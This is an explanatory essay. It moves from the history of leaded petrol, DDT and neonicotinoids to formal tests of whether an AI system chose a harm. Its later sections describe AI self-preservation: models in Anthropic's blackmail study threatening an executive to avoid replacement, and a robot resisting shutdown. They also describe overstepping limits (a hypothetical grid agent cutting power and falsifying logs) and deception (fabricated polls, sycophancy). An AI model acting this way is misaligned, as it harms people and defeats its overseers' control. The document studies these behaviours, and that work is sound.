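DDT is an insecticide that armies used in the Second World War against the lice that carry typhus and the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Farmers began using it widely after 1945. Its persistence was attractive because one spraying kept killing insects for months. But half the DDT in a field can take two to fifteen years to break down, and DDE, one of the chemicals it breaks down into, lasts even longer. DDE collects in fat, so it becomes more concentrated at each step from insects to small birds to the falcons that eat them.

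American government biologists reported in 1946 that DDT killed fish and birds. The damage to eggs took longer to find. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared peregrine eggs from museums and private collections and found that the shells had become thinner from about 1947. Some of the eggs were many decades old and, like the old ice Patterson studied, dated from before the pollution began. Researchers then fed DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, to captive birds, which also laid eggs with thin shells. Harm to wildlife was foreseeable from the 1940s, but probably nobody could have predicted that shells would become so thin that falcons would crush their own eggs by sitting on them.

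The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The Stockholm Convention, an international treaty of 2001, allows it only for controlling insects that spread disease, mainly by spraying the inside walls of houses against malaria. South Africa stopped using DDT for this in 1996, but malaria cases rose steeply, partly because the local mosquitoes were resistant to the replacement, and the government brought DDT back in 2000. Families in the sprayed houses absorb some of the DDT. The government foresaw this possible harm and accepted it to prevent a worse one, which is much easier to defend than what Octel did.

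Neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides introduced in the 1990s, are less poisonous to mammals than many older products. Farmers often coat seeds with them, and the growing plant absorbs the chemical into all its tissues, including the pollen and nectar that bees eat. French beekeepers blamed them for bee losses in the mid-1990s, and France suspended the use of one neonicotinoid on sunflowers in 1999.

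Safety tests had mostly counted the bees that died after a short exposure. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, had criticised the lead industry for something similar at the 1925 conference, saying that a count of deaths leaves out people who survive with damaged minds. In 2012 the ecologist Penelope Whitehorn and her colleagues gave bumblebee colonies neonicotinoid doses similar to those in treated fields. The colonies survived but produced 85% fewer new queens than untreated ones. The evidence for honeybees is more mixed. A large field experiment published in 2017 found harm in Hungary and Britain but some benefit in Germany. The European Union restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013 and banned them outdoors in 2018.

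### The delay between warning and action

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes of case studies on how societies respond to such hazards. The cases include lead in petrol and DDT. Most are what the agency calls false negatives, in which early warnings did not lead to preventive action. The delays for the substances described here were roughly as follows.

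| Product | Early warning | Major restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | Clark's letter, 1922 | National limits on lead, 1973 | 51 years |
| DDT, United States | Report on fish and birds, 1946 | Ban on most uses, 1972 | 26 years |
| Neonicotinoids, France | Beekeepers' reports, mid-1990s | Suspension on sunflowers, 1999 | About 5 years |
| Neonicotinoids, European Union | Beekeepers' reports, mid-1990s | Limits on three products, 2013 | Nearly 20 years |

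The delays depend partly on what counts as a warning. Clark's letter was a prediction, whereas the biologists of 1946 had dead fish as evidence. Measured from Patterson's article, the American delay for lead would be eight years.

In its first volume, published in 2001, the agency drew 12 lessons from 14 earlier cases. It advised governments to monitor health over the long term, to compare a product with its alternatives, to keep regulators independent of interested parties, and to act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for complete proof. The Americans of the 1920s did none of these things. The monitoring that the medical committee asked for never happened. Cumming had meant to spend two or three days of the conference on alternatives, but the conference ended without any discussion of them. A company that wanted to sell lead paid for the research on its safety.

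However, a collection of disasters is bound to make regulators look bad. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, Maynard complained that there is no way of knowing how often regulators get things right. The agency partly answered a related objection in 2013 by adding a study of false alarms, in which governments had restricted something that later proved harmless. The study found few of them compared with the false negatives. But even a complete count of false alarms would leave out the warnings that worked. If the United States had banned leaded petrol in 1925, Henderson's prediction would have been self-defeating in Merton's sense, because the ban would have prevented the harm he predicted. Historians might now think he had scared the country into giving up a useful fuel. The case studies are good evidence of how delays happen, but not of how common they are.

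### Whether lead was an accident or a structural risk

Writers on AI risk often use leaded petrol as an example of an accident. CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, lists it under that heading, among technologies that people released and only later discovered to be harmful. This is true of CFCs, which are on the same list, but the warnings about lead came before the launch. The textbook's next heading, "Indifference", is for creators who discover a problem and release the product anyway, often for profit. Leaded petrol fits better there, at least from the point at which the companies knew. (The AI researcher David Krueger has objected to the word "accident" for AI risks too.)

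Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object more broadly that both "misuse" and "accident" direct attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They argue that this makes it easy to overlook how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. They count a risk as structural if a change in one person's behaviour, such as an attacker's or an engineer's, would have left it much the same.

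Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways before the First World War. Armies planned to mobilise by train, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A country that waited risked facing an enemy already in position. On one reading of the war's origins, many governments thought they were defending themselves, and this pressure helped turn the crisis into a general war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

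They also use structure to explain a failure that looks like an ordinary accident. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

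The Uber crash doesn't pass the article's test very well. A working brake would have saved the pedestrian, and an attentive safety driver might have too. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which published its findings after the article appeared, said the probable cause was that the driver had been looking at her phone. Uber's incentives made such a crash more likely, but several people could each have prevented this one. The railway case is a better example, if the history is right, because one stationmaster or general behaving differently would have changed very little.

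In 1923 GM, which had discovered the leaded petrol additive, could have prevented the harm by choosing one of the alternatives it knew about. Rivalry with Ford made lead tempting but didn't force the decision. By the mid-1930s, a refiner who gave up lead would have lost customers and left the air almost as dirty. Every major American brand except one sold leaded petrol, and Ethyl refused to let dealers wholesale its additive if they used alcohol in other fuels. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. A farm-based alcohol blend reached 2,000 filling stations, but it cost wholesalers an extra penny to handle, and its plant had closed by 1939.

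Governments ran into the same difficulty. European trade rules prevented Germany from banning leaded petrol in the 1980s, so it taxed unleaded petrol less until most drivers switched. In the United States, the Clean Air Act bound every carmaker, so none had to fear that its rivals would escape the cost.

"Structural risk" is therefore a better description than "accident" of why leaded petrol stayed in use. It describes less well how leaded petrol began, and it can understate the responsibility of the people who introduced it, because a company that spends ten years making its product hard to avoid has helped create the resulting structure.

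### Measure, restrict and replace

The remedy was much the same for lead and the pesticides. Researchers measured how much of the substance was reaching people or animals, then established what each dose did. Governments restricted the substance or made users replace it.

The dose of lead that worried doctors kept falling as their measurements improved. American health authorities set the threshold for an elevated level in a child's blood at 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s, 25 in the 1980s and 10 in the early 1990s. An analysis of seven groups of children, published in 2005, found that a rise from less than 1 microgram to 10 lowered IQ by about six points, more than a further rise from 10 to 20 did, and that there seemed to be no safe level.

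A replacement needs the same checks as the original product. Benzene was one of the alternatives to lead in the 1920s, and it later turned out to cause cancer. Farmers who gave up DDT often turned to organophosphates, which break down faster but are far more poisonous to the people who spray them. Neonicotinoids later replaced many organophosphates.

This remedy works because the hazard doesn't change when people study it. Lead didn't become harder to find after Patterson learned to measure it, or less harmful while Needleman was collecting teeth. A bad study can mislead people for decades, as Kehoe's did, but others can still discover the facts. People who sell a hazardous product do react to research, and the lead companies responded to findings they disliked by suing and putting pressure on researchers. They could delay the measurements and the laws, but they couldn't change what a given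 dose of lead does to a child.

Acting slowly still does harm when a substance persists. American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year when the EPA set its limits in 1973. Much of the lead that fell beside roads is still in the soil, and children can swallow it with dust.

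## What makes a harm a system's own choice

Unlike a particle of lead, the grid agent in the cost-target case had several options, and it cut off the town because doing so would help it meet its target. Saying that it chose the blackout is a claim about what it would have done in other circumstances, for instance if the cut had saved no money. People can test this claim without knowing whether the agent is conscious. Philosophers and computer scientists have made the claim precise in different ways, and they disagree about how much a system must do to count as making a choice.

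### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive account. *Intentional Systems* (1971) discusses systems, such as a chess computer, whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. A physicist could in principle predict the computer's next move by tracing the current through its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance. A programmer could read the code and assume that it works as written, which he called the design stance. Most opponents take the intentional stance, which is much easier. They suppose that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move.

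The observer first assumes that the system is rational, then works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone who applied this method to the grid agent would suppose that it wants to keep costs under the set figure and believes its own forecast, and could predict the blackout from that without reading its code.

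Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy someone uses to predict it. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes Dennett's conclusion that some computers undeniably qualify, whether or not any computer can be conscious. Stich points out that any object counts if people can usefully predict it by assuming it will behave rationally. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark*, Dennett sometimes applied this strategy even to a thermostat, which one can describe as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing it is at 18. But anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict it just as well without mentioning beliefs.

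Even if choice depends on the observer's strategy, it may still reflect something objective. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone and so had no use for beliefs or desires. He argued that they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that can be described only from the intentional stance. For example, a woman who wants to reach her sister's wedding may drive, take a train or ask a neighbour for a lift. These journeys have little in common physically, but anyone who knows what she wants can predict that she will turn up.

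The intentional stance helps predict what an AI system will do, but it is less useful for deciding whether a past harm was a choice, because a system can behave as if it had a purpose when it has none.

### Adapting when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

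Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. Let *p* be the probability that it ends up on the side it chose, so that it slips to the other side with probability 1 − *p*. Let *q* be the probability that the cheese is on the right. Kenton and colleagues set *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.9. A mouse that goes right can find the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when it is on the left. The probability of finding it is therefore

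*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Going left succeeds with probability 0.3, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* falls to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the two figures swap and it should go left. Making the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25 has the same result, because the mouse is then more likely to arrive on the right if it sets off to the left.

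The formal condition compares the mouse's policy, written π, in two versions of the world:

P(π | do(*q* = 0.9)) ≠ P(π | do(*q* = 0.1))

Here P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The word "do" means the experimenter sets *q* deliberately, which rules out a hidden factor moving both the cheese and the mouse. The whole line means that changing the cheese's location changes the mouse's policy.

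Two more experiments show why the policy changes. In the first, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the effects, it should stop responding to *q*, because its choice no longer has any effect. In the second, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

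Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat will not adapt, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy it produces is frozen after training and in general doesn't adapt.

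An analyst can also miss an agent by looking at too small a part of a system. In a common design called actor-critic, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the best estimate. The actor responds only to the critic's estimates, and the critic aims only to make them accurate. Kenton and colleagues show that the two components together adapt to how the world produces reward, so an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent will wrongly conclude that nothing in the system aims to influence the world.

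### The switching test

Their definition suggests a test for the cost-target case. Suppose that cutting off the town would keep the month's costs under the target with probability 0.9. Asking factories to move some of their work to the night would harm nobody but would succeed with probability 0.6. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, each plan's expected value is its probability of success. An agent that responds only to the target will cut off the town, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

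Now the regulator introduces a fine for every household that a utility disconnects, and the operators give the agent the new rules. The probability that cutting off the town succeeds falls to 0.5, while the factory plan stays at 0.6. If the agent switches to the factory plan, it was using the blackout plan to reach its target. If it keeps cutting off the town, it wasn't responding to the plan's effect on the target, and a fixed rule or a fault becomes a more likely explanation.

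The test can go wrong if the agent never received the new rules, because it would then not switch, however carefully it weighed its options. The test can also go wrong if the agent has a second aim. Suppose training has left it with a preference for blackouts that is worth 0.2 on the same scale. The harmful plan would then be worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 after the fine, still more than 0.6. This agent is responding to effects, but it will not switch until the plan's probability of success falls below 0.4. Testers should therefore lower the probability in steps and also vary other effects of the plan, including the blackout itself.

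Many AI systems give different answers to the same question, so chance can also affect the result. If a system picks the harmful plan in 88 of 100 runs before the change, a fall to 80 afterward could easily be luck, but a fall to 9 would be hard to explain that way.

Passing the test shows that a system selected the harmful plan for its effects, but it doesn't show which of the plan's many effects the system was aiming for.

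### Means and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. The agent intended it if, were the outcome going to happen anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer the action it took. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

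The main condition in their formal definition can be written in slightly simplified form as

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed in *W*]

On the left, π is the policy the agent followed, *U* is its utility (a number for how well things turn out by its own standards), and E is the expected value, or the average over everything that could happen by chance. On the right, π′ is another policy the agent could have followed. *Y* is a set of outcomes that includes the one in question, and *W* is the set of circumstances in which those outcomes are fixed as they would have been under π, even though the agent follows π′. The inequality holds if π′, with *Y* fixed in this way, has at least as high an expected utility as π.

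*Y* can contain more than one outcome because an agent may have several reasons, none of them enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, but would not give for only one of these reasons. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. They require *Y* to be as small as possible so that side effects like this don't count as intended. *W* must also be as small as possible. A video app may intend to keep its user watching, but not on the nights when he falls asleep with the app running, because he would have "watched" whatever it showed him.

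The cost-target agent's blackout meets the condition. Cutting off the town has an expected value of 0.9, and the factory plan, which asks factories to move their work, has an expected value of 0.6. Suppose a storm is about to cut off the town anyway. If the agent then uses the factory plan, it gets the savings from both, so its chance of meeting the target is at least 0.9. The factory plan is now at least as good as the blackout plan, so the agent intended the blackout.

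Suppose instead that the agent's harmful plan is to start up an old coal plant. The utility has told it to leave the plant shut because the smoke blows across the town, but coal is cheap and the plan would meet the target with probability 0.9. To test whether the agent intended the smoke, suppose a forest fire is about to fill the town with smoke anyway. The fire would leave the factory plan's probability of success at 0.6, because smoke saves no money. The agent would still prefer the coal plant, so the smoke is a side effect of its plan.

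The smoke is an unintended consequence because neither a person nor the agent aimed at it, and it is also autonomous harm because it came from an act the agent chose against the utility's instructions. It belongs with the blackout when engineers decide what to do about it. The agent had all the relevant facts, so better information, which would have helped in the overload case, would not help here.

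This matters more when the potential harm is greater. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* argues that massive harm could come from subgoals that an AI sets itself to achieve a goal people gave it. In one of its examples, an AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus to kill much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle. The deaths are a means to its goal. In another, an AI turns most of the planet into computing equipment to pursue its goal better, and destroys humanity as a side effect. Few people would want to leave that AI out of the third category, even though the deaths were not its means.

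A system's means to its goal can look harmless in the design. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. If it resists being switched off before the coffee arrives, it does so intentionally, because it would have no need to resist if it were certain to keep running anyway. Kenton and colleagues found a less obvious case in a proposal for safer recommendation systems. Such systems might push people towards extreme views to make their clicks easier to predict. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicted, rather than for real clicks, which was meant to remove any reason to change the user's opinions. But engineers usually build these models from the behaviour of past users. If people began to react differently to extreme content, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's recommendations. Influencing opinion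 could therefore still be a means to the system's goal.

### Testing real systems for intention

An outsider seldom knows a real system's utility, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour:

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* fixed in *W*)

*M* is a causal model of the situation, meaning a diagram of what affects what and the rules for how. Γ (gamma) represents the system as a function that returns a policy for each version of the situation. If the policy changes when *Y* is going to happen anyway, the system intended *Y*. Ward and colleagues prove that this agrees with their first definition when a system always finds the best policy and changes its policy only if it gains from the change. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

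They apply the definition to a program that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the program appeared to be trying to get it. When the researchers put the coin right in front of the program, the program still ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, its reason for running there. Another version, trained with coins in many places, did change course to get the coin.

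Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. This suggests that it had been trying to get him medical attention. In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, but it kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

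A third trial shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the new sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, teaching him may have been intentional. Changing a sentence in a prompt can alter what a model takes to be true or which of its aims prevails, and the reply alone doesn't show which changed. These trials were demonstrations with individual conversations, so they are better evidence that the method can be applied than of what GPT-4 intended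 in general.

The three accounts take different amounts of work to apply. Dennett's stance requires only a record of behaviour that is easier to predict by assuming a purpose. The definition in *Discovering Agents* requires experiments that change the effects of the system's actions in a way the system can learn about. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires a causal model in which the investigator can hold one outcome fixed while the action changes, but it gives the most specific answer. The coal-burning agent is an intentional system on Dennett's account and an agent under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, but under Ward and colleagues' definition it did not intend the smoke.

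### DeepMind's intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

To cover very different kinds of harm, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind count a harm as misalignment when the system's output has "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. In their example, a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't mentioned it. This is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the harm depends on a fact that the system didn't have.

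Intrinsic reasons come from wrong inputs to training, such as a reward for the wrong behaviour, or from flaws in what the system has learned to believe or pursue. A reason counts if researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it, even if the system can't state it. Shah and colleagues compare such reasons to unconscious biases, which people act on without being able to describe them.

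This makes misalignment a very broad category. It includes lending software that rejects too many applicants from minority groups because some part of it responds to the applicant's group. It also includes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shah and colleagues cite a test by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which a model's opinion of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Another example is a trading system whose training rewarded fraud that escaped detection, so it "honestly believes" its fraud is legitimate. The most extreme example is an AI city planner that fabricates polls and hides complaints to get its favourite plan adopted.

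Many of these would fail the switching test. If rejecting an applicant began to raise the bank's losses, ordinary lending software would keep rejecting the same people until someone retrained it, so it isn't choosing to harm them in the sense that the grid agent chose the blackout. Sycophancy is harder to place. A model may agree with users because it expects agreement to please them, or only because its training made agreement a habit. One could test this by telling the model that a particular user dislikes being agreed with. The city planner's false polls look much more like a choice, because their effect on the officials is the only apparent reason for making them.

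The border between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons can also be unclear. An AI system took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese on, which Shah and colleagues class as a mistake. A better model would have recognised the joke in the same text, so the cause lay in the model's abilities as well as in what it had read.

The broad category of misalignment is useful because it groups harms whose causes are intrinsic to the system, which engineers can look for by examining the system itself. To find mistakes or misuse, they also have to study where and how people use it. Grouping biased lending software with a scheming planner makes sense for this search. But the category is too wide for deciding whether a system chose a particular harm. The experiments that change effects or fix outcomes are more informative for that.

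### Thermostats, worms, insects, toads and dogs

A machine or a pest can adapt or spread without choosing the harm it causes. This is true in several of the cases where people sometimes say it has "a mind of its own" because it did something nobody wanted.

| Case | Does it adapt? | Does it spread by itself? | Does it choose the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, but its designers would | No | No |
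| Computer worm of 1988 | Only in ways its author wrote in | Yes | No |
| Resistant insects | The population does, over generations | Yes | No |
| Cane toads | Each toad a little, the population more | Yes | No |
| Guard dog | Yes, within its own life | No | Sometimes |

Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater. On a cold night, the thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it running as the room gets colder, until the pipes freeze and burst. A system that selected its actions for their effects would have switched the cooler off. The burst pipes are an unintended consequence of the electrician's error.

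In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It could enter computers through software flaws or by guessing passwords. When one method failed it tried another. Morris had written every alternative into the program, so the worm was not adapting, although it can look that way. The worm usually left a computer alone if a copy was already running there. Morris worried that administrators would fake the sign of a running copy, so he made the worm ignore it one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until thousands of computers became extremely slow or stopped. Clogging the computers also made it harder for the worm to spread, but it kept copying itself at the same rate. Morris did respond, and a friend of his posted instructions for stopping it. Morris had meant the worm to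 enter other people's computers without permission, but the breakdowns were an unintended consequence.

Insects that evolve resistance are a more difficult case, because something does adapt. Within a few years of the first widespread use of DDT, houseflies in several countries were surviving it. A few flies already carried genes that protected them, and these flies left more offspring. No individual fly changed its behaviour in response to the poison. If we treat the population and natural selection as a single system, it adapts much as a training process does. But selection responds only to past effects. If a farmer announced that he would use a different insecticide next year, the population would not start to change until flies began to die. Some AI systems do respond to an announcement, as GPT-4 did to the news of an ambulance. Harm to people also plays no part in the flies' resistance,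 which would have spread just as fast if flies carried no disease.

Cane toads also spread by themselves. In 1935 scientists working for the Queensland sugar industry imported about a hundred of them from Hawaii and released their young to eat the beetles damaging the cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they are poisonous, and they killed large numbers of the native animals that tried to eat them, such as quolls (cat-sized marsupials) and monitor lizards. Their front advanced about 10 kilometres a year at first and later more than 50, partly because the fastest toads reached new ground first and bred with one another, which produced toads with longer legs. A toad probably qualifies as an agent when it hunts, since it turns to follow a moving insect. But it doesn't kill a quoll to get anything. The quoll dies because it attacks the toad and the toad's skin is poisonous.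 The deaths are an unintended consequence of the decision to release the toads, though the entomologist Walter Froggatt warned at the time that the toads might become as great a pest as the rabbit.

A guard dog comes closest to the third category. Many dogs bark at a stranger and bite only if he doesn't leave, so the bite is a means of driving him away. If the owner orders the dog to attack a neighbour, the harm is misuse, but if the dog bites a guest it has learned to leave alone, it has chosen a harmful act against the intentions of its trainer and owner. (A dog that snaps when someone treads on its tail is probably reacting by reflex, not choosing.) Harm of this kind is therefore much older than AI, and the law has long had rules about who pays for it.

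### Whether computers can have intentions of their own

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that computers have no intentions of their own in the sense that moral agency requires. On the traditional account, a moral agent has mental states such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act that causes its behaviour. Johnson accepted that a computer's internal states cause its behaviour and that this behaviour can hurt people. But she denied that these states are mental states, or that a computer can form an intention freely, as a person can. She also denied that computers are neutral tools. Designers build their purposes into a system and users add theirs, so a computer's behaviour results from the intentions of both, together with what the system is set up to do.

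This describes the intruder case well, since the grid agent carried out a person's order. It explains less about the cost-target case. The utility supplied the target, but neither it nor the designer supplied the plan to cut off the town, and nobody wanted a false log entry. Johnson could answer that people built the agent's ability to make plans and remain responsible for what it does. That may be true about responsibility, but an investigator who wants to know why the lights went out still has to look at how the agent selected its plan.

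Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had separated these questions two years earlier, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They counted a system as an agent if it responds to its environment, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. A system can meet all three conditions without having a mind. They added that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of detail at which one observes it. Their example was a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches it over many games sees a player that improves, while someone who knows the procedure for adding and removing beads sees a machine following a fixed rule.

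Floridi and Sanders went on to call such a system a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. They held that it can be accountable for a harm (be its source) without being responsible for it (deserve blame). The term "moral agent" is the most controversial part of their argument, since many philosophers think that an agent nobody can blame isn't a moral agent. Sorting harms by cause requires only the distinction between source and blame, not the term. Under that distinction, a utility can disconnect an agent that blacked out a town and still question the manager who set its target.

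## Incidents and experiments of 2025 and 2026 sorted by category

An investigator can sort a case by asking four questions. Did a person want the harm? Did the system have information showing that the act was harmful or forbidden? Did it choose the act as a means to another end? What is the best rival explanation? If a person wanted the harm, the case is misuse, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If nobody did, the answers to the second and third questions distinguish a mistake from autonomous harm.

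The invented examples of power cuts included the answers needed to categorize them. In real cases, investigators have to find those answers in logs, in a company's own account or in the text a model produced while it worked.

### What CSET found in the incident records

Most recorded harm from AI involves no choice by a system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses that depends on press reports. Hoffmann closely studied more than 200 incidents to derive six "mechanisms" by which AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

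| Mechanism | Who intends the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real women |
| Misuse | The user | Hateful messages in cloned celebrity voices |
| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | Tricking a chatbot into breaking its own rules |
| AI failure | Nobody | Software that miscalculated home care for disabled people in Arkansas |
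| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers who accepted a program's implausible claims of cheating in an English test |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Scheduling software that gave Starbucks workers erratic hours |

Harm by design covers an army that trains its own model to attack hospitals, which Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse leaves out. But the scheme has no mechanism for harm that a system chooses. It attributes intent only to developers, users or attackers, so an act that no person wanted counts as unintentional. The closest mechanism is AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias. AI failure was also the most common mechanism, with 89 of the 200 sampled incidents.

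An agent that breaks into another company's servers would therefore fall under the same heading as facial recognition software that misidentifies someone. The remedies Hoffmann discusses suit the software better. Testing can measure how often it makes mistakes, and a complaints procedure with human review can help people it has misidentified. An agent that looks for a way around a rule may pass the test, and it can do damage before anyone complains.

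The gap is understandable, because Hoffmann derived her mechanisms from incidents that had happened before she published them in October 2025. She also warns that press reports favour attention-grabbing cases. The missing category suggests that harm of this kind was rare or unreported until then, but it doesn't rule out such harm later.

### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence in 2025 for the third category, harm from a system's own choices, came from a laboratory experiment. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model had a goal, such as advancing American interests. The emails showed that a new executive had other plans and would replace the model with a different system that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The model could send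 emails without approval, and the researchers counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 at the top of that range. A few models did so far less often. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints to a competitor or took actions that could have killed someone. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment is when models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals", which is close to the definition of autonomous harm.

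Nobody in the fictional scenario wanted the blackmail, and it harmed no real people. The models had the relevant facts, and some wrote that blackmail was unethical before attempting it. To find out why, the researchers removed the goal conflict and the threat of replacement but left the affair in the emails. None of the models then blackmailed anyone.

This result resembles the switching test, because the models stopped when blackmail no longer gained them anything. But removing the threat to the model also removed the story's main conflict, so a model that was only continuing a thriller would have stopped too. A more informative test would keep the threat and change only whether blackmail could work, for instance by telling the model that the executive had already lost the power to cancel the replacement.

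Another result is evidence against the idea that the models were role-playing. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had been role-playing, it should have been more willing to blackmail when it thought it was in a test. The comparison is weaker than a controlled experiment, though, because the model's own conclusions determined which group each run fell into.

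### Apes, actors and staged scenarios

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and some researchers believed that apes were close to mastering language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange, and he may simply have learned that signing a lot brings treats.

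Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people would not endorse, relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies beliefs and desires. In one experiment on whether models hide their abilities, for example, the researchers told the models to give wrong answers, so the wrong answers might show only that the models follow instructions.

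Critics object that the blackmail study used a contrived scenario. According to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary work. They still show that models can do it, just as a staged car crash shows how a car can fail without showing how often drivers crash.

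They also suspect that the results seem alarming largely because of the menacing cover story. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and wavers between them. They say this is formally the same finding as a model wavering between finishing its task and shutting down, but nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity. The comparison helps identify confusion between conflicting instructions, but it doesn't test whether the prospect of hurting someone holds the model back, as the blackmail scenario can.

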